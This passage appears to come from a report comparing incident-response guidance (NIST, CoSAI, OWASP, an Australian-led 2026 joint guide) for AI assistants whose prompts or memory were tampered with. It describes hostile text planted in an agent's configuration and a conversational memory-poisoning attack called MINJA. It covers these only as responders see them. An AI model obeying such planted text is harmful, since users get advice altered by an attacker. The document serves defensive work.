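Recent official guides cover parts of this work, but they cover altered prompts less than leaked data or compromised models. NIST revised its general incident-response guide, SP 800-61, in 2025. According to CoSAI, the new version sets outcomes under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), while the previous one focused on procedures. CoSAI applies those headings to AI systems and adds prompts to the list of things an organisation should inventory.

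CoSAI addresses tampered prompts most directly. It tells investigators to ask whether an attacker intentionally modified any prompts, and its sample procedure for prompt injection has a separate branch for hostile text in an agent's configuration. In that branch, the responder takes the agent offline, alerts the security team and logs the incident, but the procedure has no step for restoring the configuration or reviewing earlier answers. CoSAI's procedure for MINJA, a memory attack carried out through conversation alone, includes deleting or relabelling the planted records, but it also has no step for reviewing answers those records have already affected.

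OWASP's containment steps for attacks on AI systems cover the system prompt mainly as something an attacker may have exposed. Its steps for removing an attacker focus on model files, training data and software libraries. After an incident, OWASP recommends assessing the effects on users and business processes, which would include decisions based on advice altered by the tampering.

The most recent of these guides is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The guide recommends that organisations have ways to return an agent to known-good behaviour, log the tools it uses and the information it retrieves, and set rules that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also says they should develop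 and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but does not specify the steps.

CoSAI suggests discussing attack scenarios every quarter and practising recovery. The retailer could do both by having someone plant a harmless sentence in a test copy of the assistant, then timing how long the team takes to find the first bad version, restore the prompt and list every affected answer.
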